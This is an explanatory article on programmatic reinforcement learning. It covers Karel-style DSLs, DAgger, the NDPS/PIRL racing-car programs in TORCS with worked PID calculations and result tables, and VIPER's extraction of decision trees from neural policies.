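# Programmatic policies in reinforcement learning: agents whose behavior is written in a domain-specific language

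## What it means to write a policy as a program

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent's policy is the rule that chooses its actions from what it observes. In most current work that rule is a neural network, which computes actions using many numbers that nobody can read as a set of reasons. Researchers in programmatic reinforcement learning instead search for a short program or decision tree, written in a small language that a designer has defined for the task. They hope these policies will be easier to understand, easier to prove safe and better at coping with new situations.

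### Policies and returns

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state (often with some chance involved) and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever came before. One run of a policy in the environment is a rollout, and the total reward the agent collects along the way is the return. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, state the goal in a form typical of the field: find the program *ρ* that achieves

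$$\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over starting states and chance events. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning uses the same formula, with a network's weights in place of *ρ*.

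Often the agent cannot see the whole state. A robot in a maze may sense only the walls beside it, so two different corners can look identical. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process, and the policy has to choose actions based on the current observation or the history of observations.

When an environment has very few states, the policy can be a table with one entry per state. Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, note that such tables soon become unmanageable as the number of states grows. Neural networks scale much further, but Shabadi et al. consider large ones very hard to interpret and computationally infeasible to verify. A program is another way to compress the table, but it compresses well only if the task has a regularity that the language can express.

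### A language for a robot

A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small programming language for one family of tasks, defined by a context-free grammar. The grammar has terminal symbols, which appear in finished programs, and non-terminal symbols, which are placeholders. Production rules specify what can replace each placeholder, and every program is built from the same starting placeholder. The programs that these rules can produce are the possible policies.

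The standard example is Karel, a teaching language from 1981 in which beginners steer a robot around a grid. Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, adapted it for research on the automatic writing of programs. The grid contains walls and markers, which the robot can pick up and put down. *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (2019) sets typical limits: at most 16 by 16 cells, and at most nine markers in a cell. With some brackets left out, this is the grammar that Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, use:

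```
Program     ρ := DEF run ( s )
Statement   s := WHILE ( b ) ( s )  |  IF ( b ) ( s )
               | IFELSE ( b ) ( s ) ELSE ( s )
               | REPEAT n ( s )  |  s ; s  |  a
Condition   b := h  |  not h
Number      n := 0, 1, ... 19
Action      a := pickMarker | putMarker | move
               | turnLeft | turnRight
Perception  h := markersPresent | noMarkersPresent
               | leftIsClear | frontIsClear | rightIsClear
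```

The vertical bar means "or". There are five actions and five perceptions, and each perception is a yes-or-no fact about the robot's own cell or an adjacent one. The language has no variables or subroutines, so a Karel program cannot store a number. Its only memory is its current position in the code and the markers the robot leaves on the floor.

Suppose the wanted policy is "if a marker is present, pick it up and move". Nine rule applications produce it:

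```
ρ
DEF run ( s )                                           ρ := DEF run ( s )
DEF run ( IF ( b ) ( s ) )                              s := IF ( b ) ( s )
DEF run ( IF ( h ) ( s ) )                              b := h
DEF run ( IF ( markersPresent ) ( s ) )                 h := markersPresent
DEF run ( IF ( markersPresent ) ( s ; s ) )             s := s ; s
DEF run ( IF ( markersPresent ) ( a ; s ) )             s := a
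DEF run ( IF ( markersPresent ) ( pickMarker ; s ) )    a := pickMarker
DEF run ( IF ( markersPresent ) ( pickMarker ; a ) )    s := a
DEF run ( IF ( markersPresent ) ( pickMarker ; move ) ) a := move
```

The same derivation, drawn as a diagram, is the program's syntax tree. Each branching point is a placeholder, and the actions and perceptions sit at the ends of the branches:

```
ρ  DEF run
└── s  IF
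    ├── b ── h ── markersPresent
    └── s  s ; s
        ├── s ── a ── pickMarker
        └── s ── a ── move
```

Many search methods modify this tree by replacing a branch with a newly generated one of the same type, so the result is always grammatical.

In the Karel environment, every action has a single guaranteed effect, which *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (2023) lists among the limitations of its experiments. Success in Karel is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on robots whose wheels can slip.

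### Decision trees, stateless programs and programs with memory

A decision tree is the simplest programmatic policy. It consists of a series of yes-or-no questions about the current observation, with an action at the end of each path.

A program without internal state can compute its action at the end of a path, for instance by choosing between two formulas for how hard to press an accelerator. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for racing-car policies of this type that also use a short, fixed window of past sensor readings. Such a program still carries nothing over from one time step to the next, so the same input always produces the same action.

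Programs with loops or modes carry an internal state from one step to the next. Carvalho and colleagues write such a policy as a function that takes an observation and an internal state, and returns an action and a new internal state. In a Karel program, the internal state is the point in the code where execution paused after the last action. In a state machine, which has several modes and rules for switching between them, it is the current mode.

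An example from Shabadi and colleagues shows why memory can matter. In one of their gridworlds, the shortest path to the goal crosses the same triangular region twice, going right the first time and left the second. A policy that assigns one action to each region cannot follow that path. Trivedi and colleagues observe that trees also handle repetition poorly, and that state machines can become unwieldy because their complexity may grow with the square of the number of modes. Loops avoid both problems but make the search much harder.

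### Why the search is hard

Training a neural network relies on small steps. The training algorithm calculates how the result would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), and shifts all the weights in a favorable direction. Programs rarely offer such a slope, since there is nothing halfway between `move` and `turnLeft`. Consider this loop:

```
WHILE ( frontIsClear ) ( IF ( markersPresent ) ( pickMarker ) ; move )
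```

The robot walks to the next wall and takes a marker from every marked cell it leaves. If `markersPresent` replaces `frontIsClear`, a robot that starts on an unmarked cell does nothing. If `move` goes inside the brackets of the `IF` instead, the robot stops permanently at the first unmarked cell with a clear way ahead, while the loop keeps running without producing an action.

Other edits don't change behavior at all. `REPEAT 2 ( move )` and `move ; move` do the same thing, which Bunel and colleagues call program aliasing. They trained a network to write Karel programs from examples of grids before and after a run. In their best variant, rewarding any correct program, instead of only the reference program, raised the share of test problems solved from 71.9 to 77.1 percent and lowered the share of programs identical to the reference from 39.9 to 32.2 percent. Because of aliasing, many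 of the edits a search tries give it no information about what to try next.

The space of programs is also enormous. Karel has ten conditions and 25 ordered pairs of actions, so there are 250 programs with the shape of the small one derived above. An `IFELSE` with two actions in each branch has 6,250 versions, and putting it inside a `WHILE` loop gives 62,500. Two such loops in a row have almost four billion versions. Random sampling with the rule probabilities Carvalho and colleagues use produces even the marker program only about seven times in a million.

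Gradient methods do work for languages that consist only of smooth operations, but most languages with loops are not in this group. Verma and colleagues found that even without loops, a search that edits programs and keeps whatever raises the return performs poorly, because the return varies so irregularly between similar programs.

### Learning from a teacher: DAgger

They changed the target of the search from maximizing the return to imitating a teacher that already performs the task well, an approach called imitation learning. The return gives one number for a whole episode, whereas a teacher can supply a good action for every step. Several methods in this field build on a version of imitation learning called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger.

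Plain imitation trains a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions. The data cover only situations the expert gets into, so one mistake can take the learner somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more mistakes. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states, its extra loss over $T$ steps can reach $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is 10, whereas errors that did not compound would add 0.1.

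DAgger collects data where the learner actually goes:

1. Run the expert, and record each state it visits and the action it takes there.
2. Train a policy to reproduce those actions.
3. Run the trained policy and record the states that it reaches, including the ones its own mistakes lead to.
4. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states, and add the answers to the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and go back to step 3.

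After a set number of rounds, the algorithm keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert may also take over some of the time during step 3, so that early, weak policies don't fill the data with useless states.

The guarantee improves to a performance gap to the expert of roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most performance that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, $u$ stays small and the gap grows in proportion to $T$, but if a mistake can't be repaired, $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. In this bound, $\epsilon$ is instead the error of the best policy in the allowed class on the states visited during training. If no program in the language comes close to the expert, more rounds of DAgger will not help.

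Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game on a track that floats in space, with a human as the expert. Plain imitation did not improve with more data, because good laps are much alike and none shows how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off completely after 15 rounds of one lap each. Labeling every new state by hand is tedious for a human, but a trained neural network can label as many states as needed automatically, which makes it a convenient teacher for programs.

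### Precursors

The idea of searching for a control program predates deep learning by decades. Around 1990 Koza, in *Evolution and Co-Evolution of Computer Programs to Control Independently-Acting Agents*, bred programs for an artificial ant that had to follow a broken trail of 89 stones and could sense only the cell in front of it. His method, genetic programming, starts from random programs, favors the ones that score well and produces new ones by swapping branches between two syntax trees. One successful program, only a few lines long, moves the ant forward if there is a stone ahead; otherwise the ant checks right, then left, and steps forward anyway. With 1,000 programs over 51 generations, 43 percent of runs succeeded. Koza calculated that a 99 percent chance of success would require testing 408,000 programs.

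*Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) uses decision trees to estimate the long-run value of each action in each state from a fixed set of recorded steps. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. In the best-performing versions, many randomized trees contribute to each estimate, so choosing an action means comparing large sums, and the policy can't be read from a single tree.

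Research on programming languages contributed the idea of restricting the search. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) describes program sketching, in which a programmer writes part of a program and a synthesizer completes it to meet a specification. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues) later gave the general problem a common form, in which a logical formula specifies what the program must do and a grammar specifies which programs are allowed. One of its examples is to find a function of two numbers whose result is never smaller than the first number and stays the same when the two are swapped. A grammar with only addition contains no solution, but one that also has if-then-else contains a program that returns the larger number. Programmatic reinforcement learning keeps the grammar but replaces the formula with the return,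 which can be used to rank programs but not to prove them correct.

### The promised benefits

Verma and colleagues gave three reasons for using programmatic policies in 2018, and later papers have largely repeated them. People can read a program, and they can use existing tools to prove properties of it. A program that does well in training should also do well elsewhere, because the language excludes most of the strange functions that a network might fit to its training data.

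Programmatic policies are not necessarily readable, verifiable or good at generalizing. A decision tree with ten thousand leaves is a programmatic policy, but it is too large for anyone to understand. A proof about a steering program can show that the car stays on the road only if the proof includes an accurate model of the car. Restricting the language can help generalization by excluding bad policies, but it can also exclude the best one. For this reason, Shabadi and colleagues describe language design as a compromise between being rich enough to express optimal policies and simple enough to keep them readable, verifiable and learnable. They also note that very little theory exists on where that balance lies. Verma and colleagues reported from the start that their racing programs could finish a lap but did not perform as well as the neural networks.

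## 2018: searching for a driving program with a neural network as teacher

In 2018, Verma and colleagues presented Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning (PIRL), the framework that produced the racing programs that could finish a lap, though more slowly than a neural network. A PIRL problem combines an ordinary reinforcement learning task with a restricted grammar, and the goal is to find the program in that grammar with the highest return. Searching directly for high returns worked badly, so the researchers first trained a neural network to drive and then looked for a short program that drove like it.

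### The policy language and the sketch

A PIRL policy takes the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far and computes the next action. Verma and colleagues wanted a language with few different ways of writing the same computation, because duplicates slow down a search. Slightly simplified, it has five kinds of expression:

```
E := c | x | op(E, ..., E) | peek(x, i) | fold(f, x)
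```

Here `c` is a numerical constant, `x` is a variable and `op` is a basic operation such as addition or if-then-else. The other two, `peek` and `fold`, work on histories of sensor readings. `peek(x, -1)` returns the latest reading and `peek(x, -2)` the one before it. `fold` reduces a sequence to a single value by applying the same operation repeatedly, so `fold(+, x)` turns the readings 2, 3 and 5 into 10. Histories grow as the car drives, so `fold` covers only a fixed number of recent readings, five in the racing experiments.

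Even this small language allows far too many programs to search. The designer therefore writes a sketch, which in PIRL is a narrower version of the grammar that contains only programs of a promising shape. If $\Pi_S$ is the set of programs that the sketch $S$ allows, and $R(e)$ is the expected discounted return of program $e$, the task is to find

$$e^{*} = \arg\max_{e \in \Pi_S} R(e)$$

How good that program can be depends on how well the designer knows the task. For driving, Verma and colleagues had a good idea of what a solution might look like.

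### PID controllers

Their sketch relies on the PID controller, a standard device in engineering that keeps a measured quantity near a target. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a version for readings that arrive at regular intervals. If $\delta_t$ is the error at time $t$, meaning the target minus the reading, the controller's output is

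$$u_t = K_p\,\delta_t + K_i\,(\delta_t + \delta_{t-1} + \dots + \delta_{t-N}) + K_d\,(\delta_t - \delta_{t-1})$$

$N$ sets how far back the sum reaches. Because the target is fixed, the last bracket equals the previous reading minus the latest one. Suppose the quantity is engine speed and the output is pressure on the gas pedal. The proportional term adds more gas the further engine speed is below its target. The integral term adds up recent errors, so a small but persistent shortfall, such as on a hill, gradually produces a stronger correction. The derivative term is negative when engine speed is rising, which reduces the gas before the speed overshoots the target. The constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ weight the three terms.

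A single PID controller may not suit every part of a track, so the sketch allows a program to switch between several of them:

```
P := peek((ε - h_i), -1)
I := fold(+, ε - h_i)
D := peek(h_i, -2) - peek(h_i, -1)
C := c1 * P + c2 * I + c3 * D
B := c0 + c1 * peek(h_1, -1) + ... + ck * peek(h_m, -1) > 0
     |  B or B  |  B and B
E := C  |  if B then E else E
```

`h_i` is the history of sensor *i*, and `ε` is the target. Each `C` is one PID controller, each `B` is a condition on the latest sensor readings, and a program `E` is either a single controller or a choice between smaller programs. The designer has fixed this overall shape, and the search must find which sensors to use, how many branches to include, and the numerical values.

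### The racing simulator

Verma and colleagues ran their experiments in TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator), an open-source game with detailed car physics. They used its practice mode, in which one car drives alone with no pit stops to plan. Their agents received 29 sensor readings and set acceleration and steering. A tutorial by yanpanlau (2016), *300 lines of python code to demonstrate DDPG with Keras*, also uses 29 readings: the car's angle to the track, 19 distances to the track's edge in different directions, the position across the track, speed in three directions, the spin of four wheels and engine speed.

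*Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) defines these quantities for a competition based on the simulator. The position across the track, TrackPos, is 0 on the center line, 1 at the left edge and -1 at the right edge. The gas pedal ranges from 0 to 1 and the steering from -1 (full right) to 1 (full left). The simulator updates the race every 20 milliseconds of simulated time.

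The reward at each step depends on the car's speed $V$, its angle $\theta$ to the track's direction and its distance $d$ from the center line. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, write it as

$$r = V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

A car that drives straight along the center line earns its full speed as reward. If it drives parallel to that line but at the edge of the track, where $|d|$ is 1, it earns nothing.

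### An acceleration program, worked by hand

On a track called Aalborg, the search produced this policy for the gas pedal:

```
if    0.001 - peek(h_TrackPos, -1) > 0
 and  0.001 + peek(h_TrackPos, -1) > 0
then  3.97 * peek((0.44 - h_RPM), -1)
      + 0.01 * fold(+, (0.44 - h_RPM))
      + 48.79 * (peek(h_RPM, -2) - peek(h_RPM, -1))
else  3.97 * peek((0.40 - h_RPM), -1)
      + 0.01 * fold(+, (0.40 - h_RPM))
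      + 48.79 * (peek(h_RPM, -2) - peek(h_RPM, -1))
```

RPM is engine speed, scaled between 0 and 1. *DDPG Keras Torcs*, the code that accompanies yanpanlau's tutorial, divides revolutions per minute by 10,000. If Verma and colleagues used the same scale, 0.40 means 4,000 revolutions per minute.

The two conditions together mean that TrackPos lies between -0.001 and 0.001, so the car is on the center line. Both branches contain the same PID controller with different targets: 0.44 on the center line and 0.40 elsewhere. Suppose engine speed has been steady at 0.40 for the last five readings. With the car centered, the output is

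```
proportional   3.97  * (0.44 - 0.40)       =  0.1588
integral       0.01  * 5 * (0.44 - 0.40)   =  0.0020
derivative     48.79 * (0.40 - 0.40)       =  0
total                                         0.1608
```

or about 16 percent of full gas. If the car is off the center line, the target is 0.40, every error is zero, and so is the output.

If the latest reading rises to 0.41 while the car is centered, the proportional and integral terms add up to 0.121, but the derivative term is 48.79 × (0.40 - 0.41), or about -0.488. The total is -0.367, which the simulator clips to zero, so the car gets no gas. The program reacts much more strongly to a change in engine speed than to a steady error of the same size.

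The definition of "centered" is also strict. On a track ten meters wide, TrackPos is between -0.001 and 0.001 only in a strip one centimeter across. The car can stay in that strip for long most plausibly on a straight, where it can safely accelerate a little more.

The matching steering program is a single PID controller, with TrackPos as its reading and 0 as its target:

```
0.97 * peek((0.0 - h_TrackPos), -1)
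+ 0.05 * fold(+, (0.0 - h_TrackPos))
+ 49.98 * (peek(h_TrackPos, -2) - peek(h_TrackPos, -1))
```

If the car has stayed at 0.1, a little to the left of the center line, the output is -0.097 - 0.025 = -0.122, a gentle turn to the right. Together, the two programs use only two of the 29 sensors. Neither uses the distances to the track's edge, so the car can't slow down for a bend ahead, and it starts to turn only once it has begun to drift off the center line. A person who knows PID control can find these limitations in the code in a few minutes, and they partly explain the slow laps.

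The programs for the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, have the same structure but different numbers. Their engine-speed targets are 0.64 and 0.60, so the car drives faster.

### Neurally directed program search

The search method is called neurally directed program search (NDPS). It builds on DAgger, the imitation method that collects the teacher's advice in situations the learner itself gets into. NDPS works as follows:

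1. Train a neural policy on the track. This is the neural teacher.
2. Drive one lap with the network and record the sensor readings and the network's actions. These records are the first set of histories, $H$.
3. Generate short programs that the sketch allows and fit their constants to the recorded actions. Put the closest imitations into a pool, try each of them in the simulator and start from the one with the highest reward.
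4. Drive one lap with the current program. For each situation along the way, compute the action the network would take, and add it to $H$.
5. Turn the current program into a set of templates: replace its constants with unknowns, delete some of its parts and regrow them from the sketch's rules, with priority for short expressions.
6. Fit the constants of each template, and select the program whose actions are closest to the network's over the whole of $H$.
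7. Measure the new program's reward in the simulator. If it is higher than before, go back to step 4. Otherwise stop and return the previous program.

The distance in step 6 is the sum of the differences between the program's actions and those of the network $e_N$:

$$d(e_N, e) = \sum_{h \in H} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert$$

For step 1, Verma and colleagues used the algorithm deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), from *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). DDPG trains two networks together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Training adjusts the actor's weights so that it chooses actions the critic rates more highly. DDPG suits driving because it can output any steering angle, whereas many earlier methods had to pick from a short list of actions.

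NDPS fits the constants with Bayesian optimization, a gradient-free method for finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or computation. The method builds a statistical model of how the error depends on the constants from the values tried so far, then uses the model to choose the next values to try.

In each round, the search selects the program that best matches the network's actions, then uses the reward to determine whether to continue. Plain imitation, by contrast, aims only to match the expert. If a program copies the network more closely but drives worse, the search stops and does not return that program.

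The search stops at the first round without improvement, so it can get stuck at a program that is better than its neighbors but far from the best. Verma and colleagues report that the result depends heavily on the starting program, which is why step 3 tests a whole pool. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) note in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* that TORCS doesn't give identical results even with the same random seed. One unlucky lap could therefore also end a search too early.

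### Lap times, and what each part contributes

Verma and colleagues compared NDPS with its neural teacher and with four weaker versions of the method. Each agent drove a three-lap race, and the times are averages per lap. Reward is the average per time step, and "none" means twelve hours of search produced no program able to finish the race.

| Agent | CG-Speedway-1: lap time | Reward | Aalborg: lap time | Reward |
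|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (DDPG) | 54.27 s | 118.39 | 1:49.66 | 71.23 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 115.32 | 2:38.87 | 54.91 |
| NDPS without branching | 1:01.60 | 115.25 | 2:45.13 | 52.81 |
| Search without a teacher | 2:07.09 | 58.72 | none | – |
| NDPS without new histories | none | – | none | – |
| NDPS without the sketch | none | – | none | – |

The program takes 13 percent longer per lap than the network on the easy track and 45 percent longer on Aalborg, the harder one. The imitation gap in reward is under 3 percent on the easy track and 23 percent on Aalborg. The sketch evidently allows a program that imitates the network well where the driving is simple. On Aalborg, either it allows no such program or the search failed to find one, and these results don't show which.

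Without the sketch, the search never found a program that could finish a race, because the language contains so many useless programs. Without new histories (step 4), the method becomes plain imitation and has the weakness that DAgger was designed to fix. The version without a teacher finished on the easy track, at less than half the speed of NDPS, but failed on Aalborg.

By contrast, switching between controllers, the sketch's main attraction, hardly matters. The search could nest up to five if-statements, but a version limited to a single controller for each action was only 0.04 seconds slower on CG-Speedway-1 and about 6 seconds slower on Aalborg. Verma and colleagues treat differences of less than one second as meaningless, since the car's starting position can cause them, and in such cases prefer the program with fewer if-statements. Most of the driving skill in these programs therefore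 comes from PID control, which the designers put into the sketch, and from well-chosen constants.

They also tested NDPS on three small control problems that are common in textbooks. In these games the agent picks from two or three possible actions, which makes a different way of fitting constants practical. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for constants that reproduce the network's action in as many recorded situations as possible. The solver did better than Bayesian optimization in all three games:

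| Game (higher is better) | Score that counts as solved | Neural network | Program, constraint solver | Program, Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot: swing up a two-part arm | – | -63.17 | -84.16 | -127.21 |
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 195 | 197.53 | 183.15 | 143.21 |
| MountainCar: rock a weak car up a hill | -110 | -84.73 | -108.06 | -143.86 |

The published program for Acrobot compares one sensor reading with a constant to choose between two actions. Programs this small reached the official threshold only in MountainCar, and the networks scored higher in every game. The solver did not help with racing, because it scales poorly when actions can take any value in a range.

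### Smooth steering and blocked sensors

The programs steer much more smoothly than the networks. Verma and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the steering commands over a race. It was 0.60 for the network and 0.13 for the program on CG-Speedway-1, and 0.90 and 0.25 on Aalborg. Commands range from -1 to 1, so their standard deviation can't exceed 1, and a value of 0.90 implies that the network, though fast, was jerking the wheel between nearly full left and nearly full right for most of the race. The program can't steer this way because a PID controller with moderate constants produces large commands only when the car's position is far off or changing quickly. Verma and colleagues also proved limits on how abruptly the programs' commands can change.

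In another experiment, they made sensors fail at random during the race. They blocked readings from engine speed and TrackPos, the two sensors that the programs depend on, with a fixed probability. The table shows how far each agent drove before it crashed.

| Track | Readings blocked | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 17 m | 200 m |
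| Aalborg | 50% | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Aalborg | 90% | 20 m | 287 m |

The difference is striking, especially since the network still had 27 working sensors that the program doesn't use. But the program wasn't safe either. With half the readings blocked, it crashed well before finishing its first 2,588-meter lap of Aalborg. The network had also been trained with sensors that always worked, so the experiment shows that this network was brittle, but not how well a network would do after training with faulty sensors.

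### Driving on unseen tracks

The result later papers cite most often comes from an out-of-distribution test. Verma and colleagues ran the agents trained on each track, without further training, on two other tracks that the team considered similarly difficult.

| Training track | New track | Program's lap time | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG Track 2 | 1:40.57 | crashed after 1,608 m |
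| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | 1:51.59 | crashed after 1,902 m |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | 3:16.68 | crashed after 1,688 m |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | 3:19.77 | crashed after 3,232 m |

The programs finished all four tracks, and the networks finished none. According to Rajabpour and colleagues, all three trained programs completed the new tracks, all three trained networks crashed, and the distances are averages across the three models of each kind.

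Three models are enough to show that such programs can transfer to new tracks, but too few to estimate how often they do. If half of all NDPS programs could handle a given new track, all three tested would still succeed one time in eight. The same calculation applies to the networks' crashes. In yanpanlau's tutorial, a DDPG network trained on Aalborg drove for three minutes on Alpine 1, a track three times as long, before it spun and stopped. This single informal run suggests that some networks transfer better than the 2018 table implies.

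The outcome of NDPS varies with the random seed. Verma, Le and their colleagues later repeated it with 25 seeds when they tested its successor, PROPEL. Of the 25 programs trained on each track, 10 crashed on Aalborg, 17 on Ruudskogen and 23 on Alpine 2. The DDPG networks had the same crash rates on every track, which suggests that a program fails where its teacher has failed to learn.

The reason for the successful transfer is also uncertain, because the programs differ from the networks in speed as well as in form. Judging by track lengths and lap times, the program averaged about 59 km/h on both Aalborg and Ruudskogen, whereas the network averaged 85 km/h on Aalborg. Slower cars can take unfamiliar bends more easily, so cautious driving may account for much of the programs' apparent advantage. The 2019 study supports this explanation. In it, a simple hand-written PID controller completed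 all five tracks without a crash in any of the 25 runs, although it needed more than four minutes for a lap of Aalborg. In their 2025 retest, Rajabpour and colleagues also found that most networks trained with a more cautious reward could handle the new tracks.

The experiments used only two training tracks, one simulator and a sketch designed for driving, so they can't show whether programs transfer better than networks in general. They do show that a designer who already knows the right kind of controller can pass that knowledge on through a sketch, help that the network didn't have.

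### Readability by definition

Verma and colleagues did not measure whether people understand their programs. They wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments" and described the programs as compact and human-readable by construction. In their framework, the language and the sketch define what counts as interpretable, so every program the search can return qualifies.

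The claim is plausible for the published examples. In *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis*, Verma (2019) condenses the acceleration policy to one condition and two calls to a PID controller, and contrasts it with a network that has three hidden layers of 600 nodes each. If those layers are fully connected, the network has more than 700,000 weights, while the Aalborg acceleration program has six different constants.

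A small program can still be hard to understand, though. A reader has to know how TORCS scales TrackPos to see that the first branch applies only in a strip about a centimeter wide. Predicting the car's behavior also requires knowing what a derivative term of 48.79 does at fifty updates per second. A control engineer could work this out, but many other people could not. The study had no human participants, so it did not test whether people could find faults in a program or predict what it would do in a given bend.

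## 2018: extracting decision trees from neural policies

The other founding method of 2018 was VIPER, which builds a decision tree using a trained neural network as the teacher. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) presented it in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Their main aim was formal verification, and they chose trees because existing software can check a tree's properties quickly. They also wanted the trees to perform as well as the networks, and pointed out that the programs of Verma and colleagues fell short of neural networks even on cart-pole.

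Like NDPS, VIPER builds on DAgger, but it also uses information from the teacher about how much a mistake in each state could reduce future reward.

### Weighting mistakes by their cost

DAgger trains a policy to disagree with the teacher as rarely as possible, and it normally counts every disagreement equally. But in a game like Pong, some disagreements matter much more than others. Moving the paddle the wrong way while the ball is at the far side of the screen does no harm, because there is time to move back, but the same move just before the ball arrives loses the point. A small tree can't copy everything the teacher does, so it matters which mistakes it makes.

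Many neural teachers can supply the missing information. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward the teacher expects to collect from state $s$ onward. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total if the agent first takes action $a$ and the teacher takes over afterwards. Bastani and colleagues define the loss of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ as

$$\ell(s,\pi) = V(s) - Q(s,\pi(s))$$

This is the reward that $\pi$ loses by taking one action. They proved that the expected sum of these losses over a rollout of $\pi$ equals the difference between the teacher's return and the return of $\pi$. A tree could therefore disagree with the teacher in every state and still earn the same return, provided that each disagreement had zero loss.

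The exact loss depends on which wrong action the tree takes, which makes it awkward to minimize. VIPER therefore uses a simpler quantity that depends only on the state:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

This weight is the loss from taking the worst possible action in state $s$, so counting each disagreement as $w(s)$ never understates the true loss.

Suppose a paddle game has three kinds of situation, and the training data contain 100 records. The teacher's values, in expected future points, are as follows.

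| Situation | Left | Stay | Right | Weight | Records | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far away | 9.9 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 90 | 35% |
| Ball halfway | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 35% |
| Ball about to land on the left | 10 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 31% |

DAgger counts every record equally, so a tree that is wrong only in the last situation disagrees with the teacher in just 1 percent of the records. Weighting the records raises the tree's error to 31 percent.

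### A policy that agrees more and earns less

Bastani and colleagues constructed a small decision process in which choosing a policy by the usual count of errors gives the wrong one. For one convenient choice of its two free constants, the process is a corridor of 19 cells, numbered from -9 to 9 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 0 and has 30 steps. Stepping down from cell -8 earns a reward of 30, and reaching cell 9 earns 29.5. There is no other reward, and an impossible move ends the episode. The teacher walks left to cell -8, steps down and earns 30.

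Now compare two very simple policies:

| Policy | Cells on its path where it agrees with the teacher | Return | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 of 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Always right | 1 of 10 | 29.5 | 0.5 |

The policy that always goes left makes one mistake, walking past cell -8, and earns no reward. The policy that always goes right differs from the teacher in nine cells, but its first eight steps don't reduce the attainable reward, because the teacher could still turn around and reach the larger reward in time. Only the step into cell 9 reduces it, by 0.5.

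The exact loss ranks the two policies correctly, but VIPER's weights do not. In most cells, stepping down is impossible and attempting it ends the episode, so the worst action loses 30 in every cell from -8 to 8. The first policy therefore has one error of weight 30 and the second has nine, so the weighted count still favors the first, which gets no reward. Weights help only where states differ in how bad their worst action is, as they often do in Pong, where a bad move matters much more when the ball is close.

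### The algorithm

Bastani and colleagues call DAgger with the weighted loss Q-DAgger. VIPER is its adaptation to decision trees:

```
VIPER(environment, teacher π*, values Q, M rollouts, N rounds)
1  D ← empty;  policy_0 ← π*
2  for i = 1 to N:
3      run policy_(i-1) for M rollouts; record each state s it reaches
4      label each s with the teacher's action π*(s); add the pairs to D
5      D' ← pairs drawn from D with probability proportional to w(s)
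6      policy_i ← CART(D')
7  return the best of policy_1 ... policy_N in validation
```

The algorithm collects and labels rollouts (lines 1 to 4) and chooses the best policy at the end (line 7) in the same way as DAgger, with the latest tree as the learner. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten rollouts each.

Line 5 applies the weights by drawing a new training set in which states where a mistake does more harm appear more often. Because the weights are applied through sampling, the tree-building method needs no changes. In the paddle example, the one record of a ball about to land would make up about 31 percent of the new set. States with a weight of zero do not appear in it.

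CART (line 6), short for "classification and regression trees", is a standard method from 1984 that builds a tree from the top down. At each node it compares possible splits, each defined by one input and one threshold, and chooses the one that best separates the actions. It then repeats the procedure in each of the two resulting groups. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini index, is $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of records with action $k$. A group that is half "up" and half "down" scores 0.5, and a group with a single action scores 0.

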